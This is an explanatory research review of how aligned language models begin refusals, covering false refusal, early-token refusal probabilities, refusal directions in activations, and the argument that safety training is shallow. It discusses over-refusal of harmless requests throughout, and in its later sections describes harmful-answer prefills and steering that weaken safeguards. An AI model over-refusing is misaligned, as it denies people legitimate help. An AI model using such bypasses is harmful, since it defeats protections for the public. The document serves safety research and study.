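# Early-token refusal priors in aligned language models, and what unlikelihood penalties do to them

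## What a refusal opening is and how a model comes to produce one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it on examples and ratings of good responses, which produces an aligned model, the kind that answers people in a chat window. Part of this second stage teaches the model to decline requests that could lead to harm. An aligned model usually begins a refusal with stock words such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The refusal opening is the first few tokens of a refusal, where a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.

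Aligned models also refuse some harmless requests, using the same opening words. Researchers call this error false refusal, over-refusal or exaggerated safety. One way to reduce it is to train the model with an unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of chosen refusal phrases. Whether this penalty stops false refusals or only changes their wording depends on how a refusal begins.

### From a request to a first word

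Someone who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program written in Python, a programming language, and a good answer names a command or a key combination. Only the verb "kill" makes the question sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same question to explain what a false refusal is.

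The model receives the request as a sequence of tokens and computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only four tokens have a real chance of coming first.

| First token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.7 |
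|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 3.0 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| "You" | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| "I" | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| "Sorry" | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A decoding method then picks one of these tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here "To", so the user gets an answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one response in five would begin with "I" or "Sorry". The program can sharpen or flatten the probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.7, about one response in seven would begin with either word.

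The decoding method affects which refusals researchers can observe. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used greedy decoding, which registers a refusal only where its first token is already the most likely one. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They asked each question ten times at temperature 0.7 and sorted the questions by the number of refusals: none, one to five, or six or more. Under greedy decoding, a question that the model refuses three times in ten would probably look like one it never refuses.

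Once the model has produced a token, it adds that token to the text and computes a fresh set of logits, and so on until it produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a request x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

In the invented example, "I" has probability 0.18. The next words are "cannot" at 0.90, "help" at 0.95, "with" at 0.98 and "that" at 0.97, each given the words before it. The full sentence "I cannot help with that" therefore has a probability of about 0.15, only slightly less than that of "I" alone.

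### Three ways to teach a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Developers collect requests paired with these responses and adjust the network to raise the probability of each response token given the request and the tokens before it. They do this by minimizing −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), averaged over the examples. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests whose target response is a refusal. Relatively few are needed. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two of the three models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests. The refusals used for training also tend to share a structure. In a sample of 256 items from a safety-tuning dataset published by Bianchi and colleagues, most refusals open with a refusal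 statement before giving a reason, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on responses it generates itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the usual procedure, which starts from an SFT model. A second network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons to score responses, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. If refusals of harmful requests score well, they become more probable, and so does whatever manner of refusing the raters prefer. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) define the ideal "hard refusal" at OpenAI as a brief apology and a statement of inability, without excess words. They illustrate a rater's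 instructions with a seven-point scale on which such a refusal earns a 7, a response loses a point for each bad trait, such as judgmental language, and disallowed content earns a 1. On such a scale "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is close to perfect, and the score doesn't reward variety. The scale is a simplified illustration, but it partly explains why stock openings exist.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, summarizes the method as a loss built on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Every training example holds a request x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and the loss is

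−log σ( β [ log P(y⁺ | x)/P_ref(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)/P_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here P_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a harmful request, y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is a harmful answer. For the Python question, developers can swap the two, making the answer y⁺ and the refusal y⁻.

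The InstructGPT procedure also includes a brake. At every token it subtracts a penalty for straying from the SFT model, and the penalty rests on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The same measure can compare an aligned model with its base model at a single position t of a response:

D_t = Σ_v P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × log [ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

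The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_t is zero where the two models agree and large where the aligned model favours tokens that are improbable under the base model. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 and the aligned model gives it 0.90, and group all other tokens into one. The divergence is about 2.4. If the base model gives a token 0.50 and the aligned model gives it 0.55, the divergence is about 0.005. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, computed this quantity at each token position. Their result underlies the argument that alignment is shallow, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few response tokens.

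### How uniform the openings are

Refusal openings were very uniform in models from 2023 and 2024. Qi and colleagues tested two of these models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The first token alone is a strong sign of whether a response is a refusal. In the data of Epifantsev and colleagues, "I" opens 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals but only 1.7% of its other responses, which more often begin with "The" or "To". Answers outnumbered refusals by about nine to one in that data, which implies that about 87% of the responses beginning with "I" were refusals. A longer phrase is more specific but misses some refusals. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the three-token phrase "I can't" accounts for about 88% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's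 refusals.

Refusals that open the same way can still differ in what follows. A refusal template is a stock refusal sentence that recurs across many responses in the training data, and some models reproduce one almost word for word. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Refusals from the other models, including the largest Llama-2 chat model, were often long and varied in language. Llama-2 thus seems to start its refusals in a fixed way but continue them fairly freely.

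Refusal wording has changed since then. Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). GPT-4o, from 2024, gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72% of those were identical. Newer models varied their refusals more and mostly gave reasons. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% in early 2026.

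The refusal still comes near the start of the response, as far as anyone has measured. Li and colleagues found that only about 3% of refusals put a substantive lead-in before the refusing words. The figure is rough because the language model that labelled the responses agreed only moderately with human coders on this feature. But the change in wording makes it harder to count refusals by their first words. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals, matches the start of each response against a list of phrases such as "sorry", "i cannot" and "i'm not able". In Li and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) opened one refusal with "I'm not going to help with this", which no phrase on that list would match.

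### The early-token refusal prior

The early-token refusal prior is the probability that a model gives to refusal openings at the first positions of its response, before it has written any of the answer. An exact version needs a set R of openings, none of which is the beginning of another. For a request x,

r(x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every opening s in R,

where the product rule supplies each P(s | x). Some models write out their reasoning before they respond; for them the count starts at the first token of the response proper.

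Strictly speaking, r(x) is not a prior, because the model has already read the request. The prior is r̄, the average of r(x) over all the requests a model receives, so it depends on the mix of requests. If 2% of requests are harmful and a model refuses exactly those, r̄ is 0.02 even though every refusal is correct. Averaging r(x) over harmless requests alone gives a better measure of false refusals.

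Most papers measure r(x), or something near it, under various names. Lu and colleagues add up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases and call the total the refusal response probability. Their list contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so the total counts some probability twice. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of first tokens only. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the log probability of "I can't" and reports an AUROC of 0.764. This means that a refused request scored higher than an answered one in about 76% of pairs, which is well above chance but much too low for a reliable detector.

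*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model on responses that begin with one special token if they are refusals and another if they are ordinary answers. After training, the softmax probability of the refusal token serves as a confidence score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the model refuses.

Fewer papers report average first-token probabilities. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, gives them for Llama-3 8B Instruct. "I" averaged 0.95 on harmful requests, while the top token on harmless ones was "Here", at 0.26. The 0.95 measures the model's reaction to harmful requests, so it is weak evidence of a standing tendency to refuse. Lu and colleagues came closer to measuring that tendency by tracking 300 general requests while fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data that included refusals. The refusal probability rose sharply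 for these requests too. They also report a value of about 10% for a normal prompt in the early and middle phases of training, but that figure comes from a single question about how hurricanes form.

Bayes' rule connects the average with the single request. In terms of odds, the ratio of the probability of a refusal opening to the probability of any other start,

odds given the request = average odds × strength of the cue

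The average odds of refusal are r̄/(1 − r̄). A cue's strength is how many times more common it is among refused requests than among answered ones. Suppose the word "kill" in the Python question about stopping a program is a weak cue, with a strength of 6, and that all refusals begin with one token and all answers with another. (These numbers are again invented.) If r̄ is 0.02, the cue raises the odds from 1:49 to 6:49, so the probability of a refusal opening is 0.11 and greedy decoding produces an answer. If r̄ is 0.20, the cue raises the odds from 1:4 to 6:4, so the probability is 0.60 and greedy decoding produces a refusal.

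Without the cue, which corresponds to a strength of 1, even the model with the higher average answers, since its refusal probability of 0.20 is less than half. A plainly harmful request might have a strength of 500, which gives a refusal probability of 0.91 at the lower average. By this arithmetic, a developer could lower the average to remove the false refusal and still keep the warranted one. But the arithmetic holds the strength of the cue constant while the average changes, and a network does not store the two separately. Training that lowers the average may also weaken the response to strong cues.

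## How much the opening words settle, and where the decision is made

A refusal opening could predict that the whole response will be a refusal. It could also cause the rest of the refusal, so that a different opening would have led to a different response, or it could be the point at which the model decides whether to refuse. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If the model decided while processing the request, and then began refusals and only refusals with "I'm sorry", the opening would predict refusals perfectly but have no effect on whether the model refused.

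### Predicting a refusal from its first words

Generating a full response and grading it is the most accurate way to tell whether a model refuses, but it is slow. Arditi and colleagues built a shortcut that needs only the probabilities of the first token. For each family of models they listed the tokens with which its refusals usually begin. The lists are very short: "I" for the Gemma and Llama chat models, and "I" or "As" (from "As an AI") for Alibaba's Qwen models. If R is the list and p_t is the probability of token t at the first position of the response, then

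P_R = Σ p_t, summed over every t in R

refusal metric = log [ P_R / (1 − P_R) ]

The metric is the log-odds of a refusal token. It is 0 when the token's probability, P_R, is 0.5, about 4.6 when P_R is 0.99, and about 6.9 when P_R is 0.999, so it separates values that look almost the same when written as probabilities.

For a small Gemma model, the metric separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also used it to filter their data, discarding harmful instructions that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero. This filtering made sense for a study of ordinary refusals, but it removed the harmless requests to which the model is likely to reply "I", which are the cases that would test the metric on false refusals.

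Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, tried to detect boilerplate (refusals, greetings, replies to thanks) after a single generation step and without a list of refusal tokens, so that an operator could stop the model early and save money. They assembled about 3,000 chats, recorded the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens, and classified each chat by the three others with the most similar log-probabilities. Across seven models, the F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of refusals found with the share of flagged chats that were refusals, ranged from 0.987 for GPT-4o to 0.999 for two reasoning models. For GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, they had log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens.

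These scores are less impressive than they look. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if its last message came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, whether or not the model refused. Most of the ordinary chats were based on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The classifier therefore learned to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, which is easier than separating refused requests from answered ones.

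Their side results are more interesting. Some of the everyday instructions were missing the text they referred to, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, and their first-token probabilities were close to those of the refusals. The same was true of a request for a Black Forest cake recipe when the operator's standing instructions forbade the model to give one. These probabilities seem to reflect that the model won't do as asked, whatever the reason.

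*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* takes its labels from the responses themselves, and there the log-probability of "I can't" did much worse, with the AUROC of 0.764 already mentioned. That figure is somewhat suspect too, because the paper's regression on these log-probabilities gives cut-offs between refused and answered requests of about −26 to −28, which correspond to probabilities below one in a hundred billion. "I can't" accounts for 88% of the model's refusals, so it can't be that improbable on requests the model refuses, although the paper concludes that refusals have a low probability even on those requests. Either the calculation went wrong or the regression distorts the scale, so 0.764 may well understate how informative the phrase is.

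A more basic limit is that refusals are rare in ordinary use, while "I" is a common word that can also open an answer, as in "I recommend" or "I think". In Epifantsev and colleagues' data, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of Qwen3-8B's refusals and only 0.8% of its other responses, but the model refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 responses. By those figures, a response that began with either word was a refusal only about 60% of the time. The proportion was higher for Llama-3.1-8B, mainly because that model refused more often.

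Longer phrases cause fewer false alarms. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, compiled a list of known refusal openings for each of seven open models and checked greedy responses to 2,650 prompts against it. Three classifier models identified the actual refusals by majority vote. The lists wrongly flagged no more than about 2% of non-refusals, but they missed 715 of 8,512 refusals, or 8%. In most of the misses, the model declined indirectly, by objecting to the request or steering away from it, or refused in words that weren't on the list.

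The share missed ranged from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen result is surprising because the model refuses blatant requests in a very uniform way. Of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard safety benchmark, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". It declined in other ways more often on the wider mix of prompts. Uniformity measured on blatant requests probably overstates how uniform refusals are on borderline ones, where false refusals occur.

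The opening words predict a refusal, and they do so well in models that refuse in stock phrases. The test needs a phrase list made for each model, and it will miss refusals that don't contain a phrase like "I can't".

### Whether the opening causes the rest

A harmful request makes "I'm sorry" more likely and also makes a refusal more likely, so the two would go together even if the opening had no influence of its own. To isolate the opening, one has to keep the request fixed and change the first words. In a model that writes from left to right this is easy to do and to interpret, because the network computes the next token from the text so far and from nothing else. The computation is the same whether the model chose "I cannot" or an experimenter put it there. The effect of opening s rather than opening s′ on request x is therefore

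P(refusal | x, s) − P(refusal | x, s′)

Qi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave each model the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, started its response with a refusal phrase and let it continue. GPT-4 then judged whether each output was harmful.

| Start of the response | Harmful outputs, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful outputs, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
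| Left to the model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The effect is very large, and since these models had never learned to refuse as assistants, it must come from pretraining. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked, and a model trained on their writing follows the same pattern. The wording also matters, since about one output in seven is still harmful after a bare apology, presumably because an apology can lead to many things, including compliance, which rarely follows "but I cannot".

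The experiment used GPT-4 to judge whether outputs were harmful, not whether they were refusals, so a base model that drifts off the subject or repeats itself also counts as harmless. The most effective phrase is already most of a refusal, so in that case the experiment tests whether the model reverses the refusal.

Qi and colleagues also tested the aligned versions of both models. Neither produced any harmful output when the response began with a refusal phrase, but the rates without one were only 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma, so the phrase could hardly lower them. All the instructions were also harmful. A harmless request affects the rest of the response differently, and "I cannot" can also begin "I cannot recommend this book highly enough". For work on false refusals, it would be more useful to know how often responses to harmless requests end in a refusal after beginning with "I cannot",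 but Qi and colleagues did not measure this.

Research on attacks also supports a causal link between a response's opening words and whether the model refuses. Aligned models refuse harmful requests less reliably once a response has begun with something other than a refusal.

That doesn't make the stock opening necessary for a refusal. Random sampling offers a natural experiment because it varies the opening while the request stays the same. Howard and colleagues took about 1,000 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at several temperatures. The table groups their categories.

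| Response | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent response that does not refuse | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclassified | 0.1% | 1.2% |

At the higher temperature, the rate of stock openings fell by 25 percentage points, but the overall refusal rate fell by only three. When the model did not open with "I'm sorry", it usually declined in another way, for instance by stating that it was there to give helpful and legal advice. Temperature affects every token, not only the first, so this test isolates the effect of the opening less well than inserting a phrase by hand, and it covers only one model. The test also does not show whether the substitute openings committed the model to a refusal as the stock ones did.

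A response can begin helpfully and still turn into a refusal. Howard and colleagues found only 31 such cases among the 8,512 refusals, along the lines of "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews". Nearly all came from two small Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. In 29 of them, the model declined before providing any of what the user wanted, and the refusal typically began about 22 tokens in. They cut every response off at 128 tokens, so they would have missed any later switch.

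In left-to-right models, an explicit refusal at the start makes a harmful answer very unlikely. Removing a particular refusal phrase has much less effect, because on a clearly harmful request the probability tends to move to other refusals.

### Where the decision forms

Locating a model's decision to refuse or comply means finding both its position in the text (before the response, at its first word, or later) and its depth in the network. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, also called blocks (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the token's activation, and the last layer's activations yield the logits for the next token. Between the request and the response, the chat format inserts a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn.

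Arditi and colleagues measured activations at these fixed tokens, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They did this for every layer and fixed token, kept the most effective candidate for each model, and called it the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations made the chat models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it was unable to provide them because yoga could be dangerous. This obviously invented excuse suggests that the stated reason for a refusal may have little to do with what caused it.

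This is good evidence that something present before the first word can produce a refusal, but weaker evidence that the decision is final by then. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at every position, including those in the response, so it continued to affect the model during generation. They also chose the direction partly by its effect on the refusal metric, which favours directions that change the first token. They excluded the last fifth of the layers from the search to avoid directions that merely promote a particular word.

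Measurements that don't intervene on the model support the same conclusion. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activation at the last prompt token, whether the model's greedy response would be a refusal. They took the labels from the actual responses, and the classifier's AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. Half the prompts were harmful and half were benign, which makes the task easier, and the AUROCs were measured on the same held-out prompts used to choose the best layer.

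This reading may already reflect the opening words, because the network computes the first word of the response at the last prompt token. In Qwen2.5-7B the classifier read block 22 of 28, by which point that computation is mostly done. Readings from earlier tokens and shallower layers are better evidence of what is settled before the opening. For Llama-3 8B, the most effective refusal direction came from layer 12 of 32, at a token five places before the response.

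Epifantsev and colleagues compared activations at almost the same spot in Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal direction they had computed themselves. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.03 for benign questions, 0.11 to 0.12 for hazardous questions that the model refused at least six times in ten, and in between for those it refused less often. The model's tendency to refuse is therefore already visible in the middle of the network, before the response begins, and shows up more strongly for questions it refuses more often. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

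However, a classifier's ability to read information from the network does not prove that the network uses it. Howard and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish ten categories of harm, such as violence and harassment. Its average AUROC was already 0.90 at the first block of Qwen2.5-7B and rose only to 0.94 by block 22. The classifier can therefore identify a prompt's topic largely from its wording, before the network has done much processing.

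*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* illustrates the same problem. Harmful and harmless prompts were about equally easy to separate at layers 8 and 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Adding the layer-10 direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless test prompts, while adding the layer-8 direction produced no refusals. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 test prompts, but the contrast is large.

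The wording of a refusal emerges in later layers than the tendency to refuse. Researchers can track the wording with a logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to show which token would rank first if the network stopped there. Howard and colleagues applied it to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B that all opened with "I'm sorry, but I". The token "sorry" ranked first in none of them at block 18, in 14 at block 22, and in all 17 by block 23. They caution that this shows where the word emerges but does not identify a causal decision point.

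The tool may cause part of this lateness, because the final step is designed for the last layer's activations and may give inaccurate results for earlier ones. Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal token's probability rose gradually between layers 11 and 25. That is earlier than in the Qwen example, but still after the layer where the refusal direction was clearest.

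Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. They computed one direction from harmful and benign prompts and another from refusing and complying responses. The two directions were almost unrelated in every layer (cosine similarity at most 0.10). Kompella and Mahajan say this replicates *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, in which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced harmfulness and refusal to different token positions. If this holds generally, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and it might also refuse a request that it doesn't represent as harmful.

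Repeated sampling can partly show where the decision to refuse is made, without examining the model's internals. When Epifantsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question ten times, the text, activations and probabilities were identical in every run until the program began drawing response tokens at random. If the model refused on some runs and answered on others, the outcome must therefore have been open until the first token or later. If it refused every time, the prompt had in effect settled the outcome.

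In left-to-right chat models that respond without reasoning first, the choice between refusing and complying is made in the opening words only for borderline requests. For clear-cut requests, earlier computation has already made the outcome almost certain. Greedy decoding hides this difference because it gives the same response every time. Many false refusals are probably borderline in this sense, since one alarming word in a harmless request favors refusal while the rest of the request favors compliance.

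### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before its response, and random sampling at any of them can change whether it refuses. Repeated runs of the same prompt therefore differ before the response begins, so even if some refuse and others answer, that doesn't show that the opening words decided the outcome.

Tests of the first token can miss the effect of reasoning. Kainan and Zychlinski included two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, but inserted an empty block where the reasoning would have gone. The models' near-perfect scores therefore reflect how they behave without reasoning.

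In many poorly aligned reasoning models, a simple classifier trained on the activations detects a strong tendency to refuse throughout the reasoning about a harmful request. This tendency drops sharply over the last few tokens before the response, and the model may then answer. A small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, contributes to the drop. Switching off about 3% of the heads can bring the success rate of harmful requests below 10%, so the tendency to refuse can be recovered.

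In these models, a refusal that seems settled during the reasoning is not yet final. The boundary between the reasoning and the response, just before the opening words, matters a great deal. The drop in refusal begins before the first word of the response, so the opening words reflect the change rather than start it.

In Sarvam-30B, which is also a reasoning model, the harm direction seems to influence refusal over many steps. Kompella and Mahajan added the direction at layer 10 during a single forward pass. This raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.7 at that layer, but the gain fell to 0.6 by layer 14, and at the output the tokens were slightly less probable than without the addition. When they added the direction at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered (confidence interval 50% to 78%). It refused only 4% of benign prompts,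 and a random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model realises its decision over the course of generation rather than in one pass. Their comparison is imperfect because it uses the probability of a refusal token in one case and refusals in finished text in the other. The repeated intervention also acted on both the reasoning and the response, so the results don't show which mattered more. They limit the claim to Sarvam-30B because the second model they examined does not reason.

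### Diffusion models

A typical diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, often those where it is most confident, rather than writing from left to right. It may fill in "cannot" in the middle of a sentence before the "I" at the start. In that case, the opening follows from the refusal rather than causing it.

In a diffusion model, the opening words might still predict a refusal, since the finished text can begin with a stock phrase whatever order the model wrote it in. Claims about what causes a refusal, or where the model decides on it, would have to refer to the tokens the model fills in first, which may not be the ones a reader sees first. Some diffusion models generate a response in blocks from left to right, and in those an early block could act much like an opening. These points are inferred from how diffusion models generate text and still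 need testing. Qi and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues, and Howard and colleagues all studied left-to-right models, so their results don't necessarily apply to diffusion models.

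## The argument that safety training is shallow

A base model will usually continue a refusal if its response begins with one, so safety training might need to teach a model little more than how to start a refusal. Qi and colleagues built a general argument on this idea, contrasting this shallow alignment with deep alignment, which would let a model return to a refusal even after it had started a harmful answer.

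The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Aligned and base models differ mainly in the probabilities they give to the first few response tokens.
2. A refusal opening is usually enough to make the rest of a response safe, even when a base model writes it.
3. Ordinary safety training does not penalise a model for changing its openings and little else.
4. Safety therefore depends on the opening, and a response that starts differently can easily become harmful.

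The second premise rests on the experiment with inserted refusal phrases. The third concerns what the training data leave out. In supervised fine-tuning, nobody naturally writes an example that gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful start, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

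Lowering the probability of whole harmful responses doesn't close this gap. Split a harmful response h into its first token h₁ and the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Qi and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns probability 0 to the first token of a harmful response, but probability 1 to the rest once that token is present. The model would never start the response itself, but would always complete it if given the first token. Less extreme probabilities can also hide this difference. For example, one hypothetical model starts a certain harmful response with probability 0.001 and then completes it with probability 0.9, while another has probability 0.03 for each step. Both produce the response nine times in 10,000, so a safety test that counts harmful responses would rate them equally, although only the second model usually abandons the response after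 starting it.

Qi and colleagues claim that shallow alignment connects several weaknesses of safety training that researchers had studied separately. They do not claim that it explains every weakness.

### Measuring the difference token by token

To test the first premise, Qi and colleagues computed the per-token KL divergence between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and between Gemma-7B and its chat version. The calculation needs a fixed text, so they paired each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position, both models were given the instruction and the harmful answer up to that point. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They describe this as alignment using most of its KL "budget" on the opening.

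The significance of low divergence depends on the text used to measure it. Low divergence 50 tokens into a harmful answer means that the aligned model assigns nearly the same next-token probabilities as the base model, and so is not about to refuse. At the same point in a refusal, it would be no cause for concern, because both models would probably continue refusing.

Only part of the early peak comes from safety training. Chat training also changes a model's format and style, and much of that change falls at the start of a response too. Lin and colleagues had already found, outside safety, that the gap between aligned and base models shrinks as a response gets longer, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge this work. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma4-31B gives its most likely first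 token an average probability of 0.995, while the base version spreads its probability much more widely. Since there is nothing to refuse in a mathematics problem, some of the peak in the Llama and Gemma curves would probably appear in any chat model, even one that had not learned to refuse.

In that experiment, the tuned model solved about as many problems when forced to start with one of its less likely tokens as it did without that constraint. A sharp peak in probability at the first token therefore does not prove that the token determines the outcome. The argument needs its second premise to establish that the first token determines whether the model refuses.

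KL divergence also counts every change in probability, whether or not it is relevant to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) trains a model to imitate a teacher version of itself and breaks down the tokens on which student and teacher differ. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the total divergence. On average, they contributed more than twice as much per token as the others, but just over half of the divergence still came from function words, style and other matters.

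A fairer test would also measure the divergence on harmless text. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, includes this comparison. After training, the divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and was very low on general data. This makes it easier to attribute the change to safety and shows that the steep fall in Qi and colleagues' curves is not inevitable.

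The original measurement rests on two 7B models, released in 2023 and early 2024. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a leading commercial model of 2026. Outsiders could hardly run it, because it requires the full token probabilities of both the aligned model and its base, and companies seldom release either. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evidence fits the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings but does not establish that post-training affects only style.

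### Training a model to recover

If safety depends on a response's opening because training never covers what follows a harmful one, then training on harmful openings should help. Qi and colleagues collected 256 triples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In training, the model reads x and the first k tokens of h, then has to produce r. The resulting texts, which they call safety recovery examples, are incoherent because they switch mid-sentence from the harmful answer to "I cannot fulfill your request."

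The training objective combines them with ordinary data:

α × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

E is an average over examples, x′ is a harmless instruction from Alpaca, and y′ is the model's response to it before this training. The second term preserves ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and drew 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones for each batch. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

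Meta has not published its alignment procedure for Llama 2, so the researchers could not repeat it with the new examples added and instead trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further. As intended, the model then diverged more from the base model at later token positions. When a response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

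This is good evidence that the original model had little protection after a bad start and that a small amount of data can add some. But 40 tokens is well within the range of 1 to 100 covered in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested bad starts of up to 500 tokens. At 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version almost never did. They looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a response that became harmless without refusing counted as a failure. Even so, the protection seems to weaken as the bad start gets longer.

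AlpacaEval is also a poor test for false refusals, which might increase when a model learns to refuse in more situations. On XSTest, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of the prompts, and the ordinary version refused 14.0%. If Zhang and colleagues used the 250 safe prompts, that is a difference of three prompts. In this one comparison, deeper refusal of harmful requests did not come with more refusals of harmless ones.

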